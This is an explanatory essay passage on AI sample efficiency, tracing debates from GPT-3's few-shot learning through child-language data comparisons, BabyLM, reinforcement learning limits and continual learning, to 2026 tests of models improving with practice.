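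Irpan's remaining reason comes closest to sample efficiency. He had expected a shortage of labels to hold the field back, because a model ten times larger might need many times more labelled examples, which people have to write. GPT-3 learned from unlabelled web text. This made training data easier to obtain, which would hold even if networks used it no more efficiently than before. Irpan also suspected that many human-like ways of learning might simply appear in larger models. But he said that learning without labels was "100% not" good enough yet, and that transfer from one task to another had improved more slowly than he'd expected.

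### A disappointed reader

Others were unimpressed, including the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), whose post *GPT-3* was subtitled "a disappointing paper". The post complained that OpenAI had published dozens of graphs of performance against model size but only two against the number of examples. On the SuperGLUE graph, performance rose from no examples to one and was then nearly flat. Nostalgebraist argued that a model that was really learning from its prompt should keep improving with more examples.

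The arithmetic tests also looked odd, because the prompts contained 50 worked sums. If GPT-3 had already learned addition from its training text, the examples could only have served to show that the task was addition, and a few should have been enough.

This criticism applies more to SuperGLUE and arithmetic than to the word puzzles. GPT-3's score at removing symbols from words rose from 45% with one example to 67% with a hundred, and such an artificial task probably did not appear in its training text.

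One small experiment did impress nostalgebraist. OpenAI had given GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked for sentences using them. When told that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited and started doing "crazy farduddles". Psychologists give children similar tests, and earlier language models had struggled with them. Nostalgebraist counted six successes in six tries and asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on a larger scale. The correct count was five out of five, because a person wrote the first sentence as an example.

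In a later comment, nostalgebraist stood by most of the post but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was just about the least interesting of its kind. The blogger had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was surprised when OpenAI began selling access to a model that worked exactly that way.

### Counting what children hear

Psychologists who study how children learn language had less reason to change their minds, because the amount of language needed to train a model had not fallen. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month. A 20-year-old who reads heavily might have taken in 400 million words, while a five-year-old who hears little speech may have heard only 6 million.

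Frank gives GPT-3's training data as 500 billion tokens, but that is the size of the collection OpenAI assembled. The model trained on 300 billion tokens, which is still 750 times as much as the keenest young reader and 50,000 times as much as the five-year-old.

Frank's more important point was about in-context learning. A child who has heard very little language can still learn a new board game at school, but a language model trained on the same amount produces "incoherent 'autocomplete'-like behaviors" and can't learn from a prompt at all. So in-context learning, which made GPT-3 look efficient, appeared only after very inefficient training. Frank offered several possible reasons for the human advantage, including inborn knowledge, the senses and conversation with adults. He also warned that tests for children are usually simpler than tests for models, which could exaggerate the difference.

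Since 2023, the yearly BabyLM Challenge has tried to narrow the gap by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, the larger limit is close to the number of words a child hears by age 13.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, reported on 32 models. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat the previous year's winner, whose best version averaged 43.5 points against 39.0 for the best newcomer. In the 10-million-word track, the best newcomers won by 42.3 to 37.4. Some of the small models were about as good as a 70-billion-parameter Llama at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which suggests that models can learn grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But they fell well short of Llama, and of people, on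 broader tests of understanding.

Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text before hard text, but changes to the network's design or its training goal worked better. The organizers had also hoped to test the models by prompting them, but gave up because models trained on so little data did not learn reliably from prompts. They cited a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, which found that the circuits needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is more than ten times what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

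The fourth BabyLM round, in 2026, kept both word limits and added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), the organizers' call for papers, describes learning language from limited input as "an enduring question".

Psychologists and the press have continued to compare language models with human learners. In June 2025 the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* estimated that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. That month Frank (2025), in *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, put the data gap at no less than three to four orders of magnitude and sometimes six. In August 2026 Wilkins quoted him as saying that toddlers begin to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but that training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator."

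### Do prompts teach tasks or only identify them?

GPT-3's few-shot results are little evidence of sample efficiency if the model uses prompts only to identify tasks, because all the learning then happened in pre-training. If the model learns new tasks from the prompts, however, it can learn quickly, regardless of how much data pre-training required.

Early evidence favored the view that examples helped models identify the task. GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none, apparently because it took several to establish that the answer should be exactly one word. In 2021 nostalgebraist, in *larger language models may disappoint you*, described experiments by another writer, janus, who found that a sufficiently clear instruction could make examples unnecessary. In 2022 Min and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that giving models examples with randomly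 chosen answers barely lowered their scores on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples evidently helped mainly by showing what kind of question and answer was wanted.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples they gave to models, so that positive film reviews were labeled negative. Small models ignored the reversal, but large ones often followed it, which they could not have done just by recognizing a familiar task. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

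So prompts do both, and the share of real teaching has probably grown as models have become larger and able to read longer texts. Knoche's 2026 examples of models using a new notation or an unfamiliar program after reading about it once also fit this. This supports the optimists, but only about what happens inside a prompt.

### How many people were persuaded?

Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about this at the time, so the evidence is mostly a few writers' impressions. Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that people first scoffed at GPT-3 and the consensus was "disappointing". Within half a year, people had tried the model, the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected it all along. Even in 2022, however, he thought the overwhelming majority of deep-learning researchers had no interest in scaling. In 2021, nostalgebraist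 described a split between people who were too impressed and people who hardly seemed to be paying attention.

Gwern, an early enthusiast, may have exaggerated how outnumbered he was. But nostalgebraist, who doubted that larger models were becoming meaningfully smarter, did not describe researchers as thinking the problem was solved either. Strong optimism seems to have been common at OpenAI and on forums such as LessWrong, and much rarer elsewhere. By 2022 several large companies were building models like GPT-3, but that shows only that they expected more data and computing power to bring useful improvements.

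The optimists were also counting on later models to fix what GPT-3 lacked. Gwern predicted in 2022 that continual learning would "just" happen once developers kept training their models during use. He later added a note saying that research still supported his prediction but that nobody was using continual learning in practice yet.

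## Why did the complaint return in 2024 and 2025, and what do its critics reply?

The optimism that followed GPT-3 depended on a growing supply of text. As long as developers could find more, they could make up for inefficient learning with more computing power. On 13 December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver that this growth was ending. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024), he credited larger pre-training datasets with much of the progress up to ChatGPT but thought the approach was nearing its limits. According to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he called data the fossil fuel of AI and reasoned that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet".

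The Chinchilla formula suggests that if the supply of tokens is fixed, a larger model reduces only the part of the loss caused by limited model size. For a compute-optimal model, that part is about half of the loss that training could still remove (45% or 51%, depending on whose exponents one uses). The rest remains unless the model learns more from each token.

Sutskever may have predicted the end of pre-training a little too early. Eleven months later he said that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of it, though he was relying on Twitter posts.

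### Many attempts for each skill

Developers also turned to reinforcement learning after pre-training, much as Irpan had suggested in 2018. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer, such as code that must pass a set of tests, and writes a solution that may run to thousands of steps. A program grades the result, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. This method has the same difficulty that the Atari agents had. The model learns nothing until it has finished an attempt, and then a single score has to serve for every step, as Sutskever explained to Patel in November 2025 in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

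In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, and training favors the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has about a 10% chance of at least one success in a group of 100 attempts, and a 63% chance in a group of 1,000. *The data black hole at the center of AI* explains that the model must already have some chance of finding the solution, which is why companies first pay experts to write worked examples.

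One remedy is a value function, which estimates how an attempt will turn out, as DQN's Q-values did. It can signal a mistake before the attempt ends, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expected value functions to make this training more efficient, but said that anything they can do is also possible without them, "just more slowly".

Silver and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) that developers had used, or would soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and should therefore rely much more on reinforcement learning. David Silver had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton was one of the founders of reinforcement learning. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which improves as the agent does. DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program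 to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

They also wanted agents to learn over months or years instead of within one conversation. A health assistant might track someone's sleep and activity, and learn from rewards based on measurements such as resting heart rate rather than on an expert's opinion of its advice.

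This would relieve the shortage of data without making the learner any more efficient. AlphaProof produced a thousand times as many proofs as people had supplied, which was practical because a computer can check proofs quickly. A health assistant can't try 100 million diets on its user, so it would have to learn from a few slow, noisy results, much like Irpan's robot. Silver and Sutton suggested that such an agent could plan with a learned model of the world, which is how EfficientZero reduced the number of samples it needed on Atari.

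### Slow learning, poor generalization and no lasting memory

The renewed complaint covers several problems, and solving one would not solve the others. A model may need thousands of attempts to learn a skill, it may then fail on a slightly different task, and it may lose what it learned in a session when the session ends. A model that could learn from a single example would still forget the lesson if nothing stored it.

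Sutskever was mainly worried about generalization. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests yet could introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspected that companies choose training tasks with public tests in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

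Sutskever accepted that evolution might explain why people see and move so well. He didn't think it could explain why they learn mathematics and programming so reliably, since neither existed until recently. He inferred that people have a better learning method. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging space and quantity. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion and was betting on new research, so he had a stake in the view that scaling was no longer enough.

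### Why a released model doesn't keep what it learns

Patel's own complaint, in a June 2025 post on his forecasts, was about memory (Patel, 2025). He wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and he rated the results five out of ten. His main objection was that the tools never improved, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing what worked. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after he had corrected about four paragraphs, but this improvement disappeared when the session ended.

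Developers could in principle keep training the weights on each user's corrections. But each weight contributes to many abilities, so changing the weights to reduce errors on a new task can damage old abilities, and the new task's loss doesn't measure that damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it still happens in large language models. The brain seems to reduce the problem by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

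To measure forgetting, researchers train a model on K tasks in order and test it on all of them after each stage. If R(i, k) is the accuracy on task k after training on task i, the usual measure is the average, over every task except the last, of

R(K, k) − R(k, k)

A model that scored 80% on a task just after learning it and 50% at the end has lost 30 points on that task. Developers have several ways of limiting or avoiding the loss:

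| Method | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Mix old training data with the new | Needs the old data and more computing power |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Freeze the model and train a small set of added weights | Suits small changes better than large new skills |
| Retrieval | Keep text in a database and add relevant passages to the prompt | The model sees only what the search finds |
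| Long prompts | Keep the whole session in view, up to 1 or 2 million tokens in some models | Older material eventually has to go |

When a session becomes too long for the prompt, many systems replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Patel found that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement after compaction because the summary had left out the reason for it. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending in a new student with written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. He acknowledged that summaries work better in software engineering, where most of what matters is already text.

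Freezing the weights also has advantages. If every conversation changed them, malicious users could teach a model to misbehave. Safety tests done before release might also no longer be valid, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out.

Google researchers have tried changing the model's design. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a test model built this way, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The benchmarks did not test whether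 HOPE could learn new skills in real use.

### Is teaching skills one by one a bad sign?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel noted that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, though people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

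Patel considered two replies. One was that companies need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn efficiently. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on without success for most of a century. He also objected that an AI researcher doesn't need skills such as making PowerPoint slides.

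The other reply was that it is cheaper to teach a skill once and copy it to every user. Patel agreed for common tools but thought that most jobs depend on local knowledge. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have another small task tomorrow. An employer values her because nobody has to build a training program for each task.

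Patel's point about local knowledge is strong, but his inference from the companies' spending is weak. A company can earn money from Excel skills now even if it expects a much better learner in three years. Patel came close to conceding this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026, where he wrote that companies can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so they can be "ludicrously inefficient" and still make a profit. If so, we can infer little from their spending about how near human-like learning is. He still thought that many jobs regularly produce problems too unusual to train for, and was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

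A commenter on the December essay suggested that many copies of an AI could make up for slow learning. If an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies collecting it at once would gather enough in a tenth of the time a person takes. The commenter admitted that this fails for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

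### Easier than it looks, or less important?

Some of Patel's critics thought the problem would soon yield. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which quotes both, does not say what the evidence was. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected that larger systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning, with no special algorithm. (He wasn't eager for it, and said he would rather companies did not offer such models to the public.)

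The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claimed instead that language models stuck at roughly their existing level, with no continual learning, would still have a transformational impact. He also answered Patel at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, where he was less skeptical than Patel on many points. Patel had guessed that if progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, a task the models could technically do, because the person learned his preferences.

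Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more technical reply under Patel's June post. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but he saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast tools. In software engineering, he thought models failed for other reasons, such as being confused.

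Greenblatt also estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3×10^23 operations in a lifetime, and said AI companies would soon use 10^27 in a single training run, over 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as the best people, using the same amount of computation as a brain, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once when given that much more. He concluded that AI would probably automate AI research before it matched human sample efficiency. The brain estimate is very uncertain, but if AI does automate AI research first, low sample efficiency is no reason to expect slow progress.

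Patel and some of his critics were closer on dates than a reader would expect from their arguments. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. A commenter who had worked on the forecast AI 2027 gave even odds of this by the end of 2028, mainly because he expected AI to speed up the research.

### Tests of learning in 2026

In July 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested whether models improve with practice by having them play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, 10 or 30 times in a row (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). The models could take notes and were told that only the last fifth of their games counted. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 objectives out of 21. They tried few different decks and kept losing cards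 to avoidable damage. Newer models did better than older ones only because their scores started higher.

The researchers then gave the models an experienced player's advice, which added just 2 to 3.5 objectives. So the models' own poor notes were only part of the problem, since they also made limited use of good ones. (A later, more detailed guide helped more.)

The result did not last long. Epoch began to measure learning as the difference between a model's score after eight practice games and its score with no practice. Each score was the better of two scored games. In July the difference was zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit had criticized the test for not drawing out the models' full ability, so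 the true gains may be larger.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts, but Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* attributes this to one overpowered card. The best human player had also used the card, and the researchers have since banned it.

GPT-6 Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. This is close to a direct test of sample efficiency, because it counts the actions a player needs to work out and finish each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, the model needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and that it needed about half as many on average. The organizers had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. They caution that the games are small and fully predictable, unlike most of the world.

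The model scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 98.6% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and used OpenAI's own compaction. This fits Patel's complaint that written notes lose a great deal, but it also shows that developers can avoid much of the loss without changing the weights.

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where changing a model's weights is necessary. They tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, most of them on a model with 8 billion parameters. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised the model's score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the next stage, on biology. A method that trains the weights while keeping the model's answers close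 to its previous ones finished at or above the starting level on all three subjects.

But that second method did badly when the task was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO handled changed facts better but struggled to predict share prices from company filings, where the reward was mostly noise. Harrington and colleagues concluded that instructions and notes alone are not enough in most settings, and that no single method suits every kind of change. Their model was small and did not use extended reasoning, so larger models may do more with notes.

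*Continual Learning Bench* (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026) supports Lambert's preference for simple methods. The benchmark runs each series of tasks twice, once with memory of earlier tasks and once without, and counts the difference in results as learning. Simply keeping past experience in the prompt worked better than dedicated memory products.

Whether Douglas's prediction came true depends on what counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (August 2026), a survey, counts memory systems, skill libraries and evolving prompts as well as changes to the weights. By that standard, models made real progress during the year. But an extra five objectives after eight practice games is well short of what Patel had asked for, a model that keeps improving for months as an employee does.

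Capabilities grew quickly meanwhile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. This supports Greenblatt and Mowshowitz's claim that AI could achieve a great deal before it learned like a person. It doesn't refute Patel's view, in June 2026, that training itself had become only slightly more sample-efficient and that most of the gains came from more and better data. ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a trained model works out a new game, but not how much data was used to train it.
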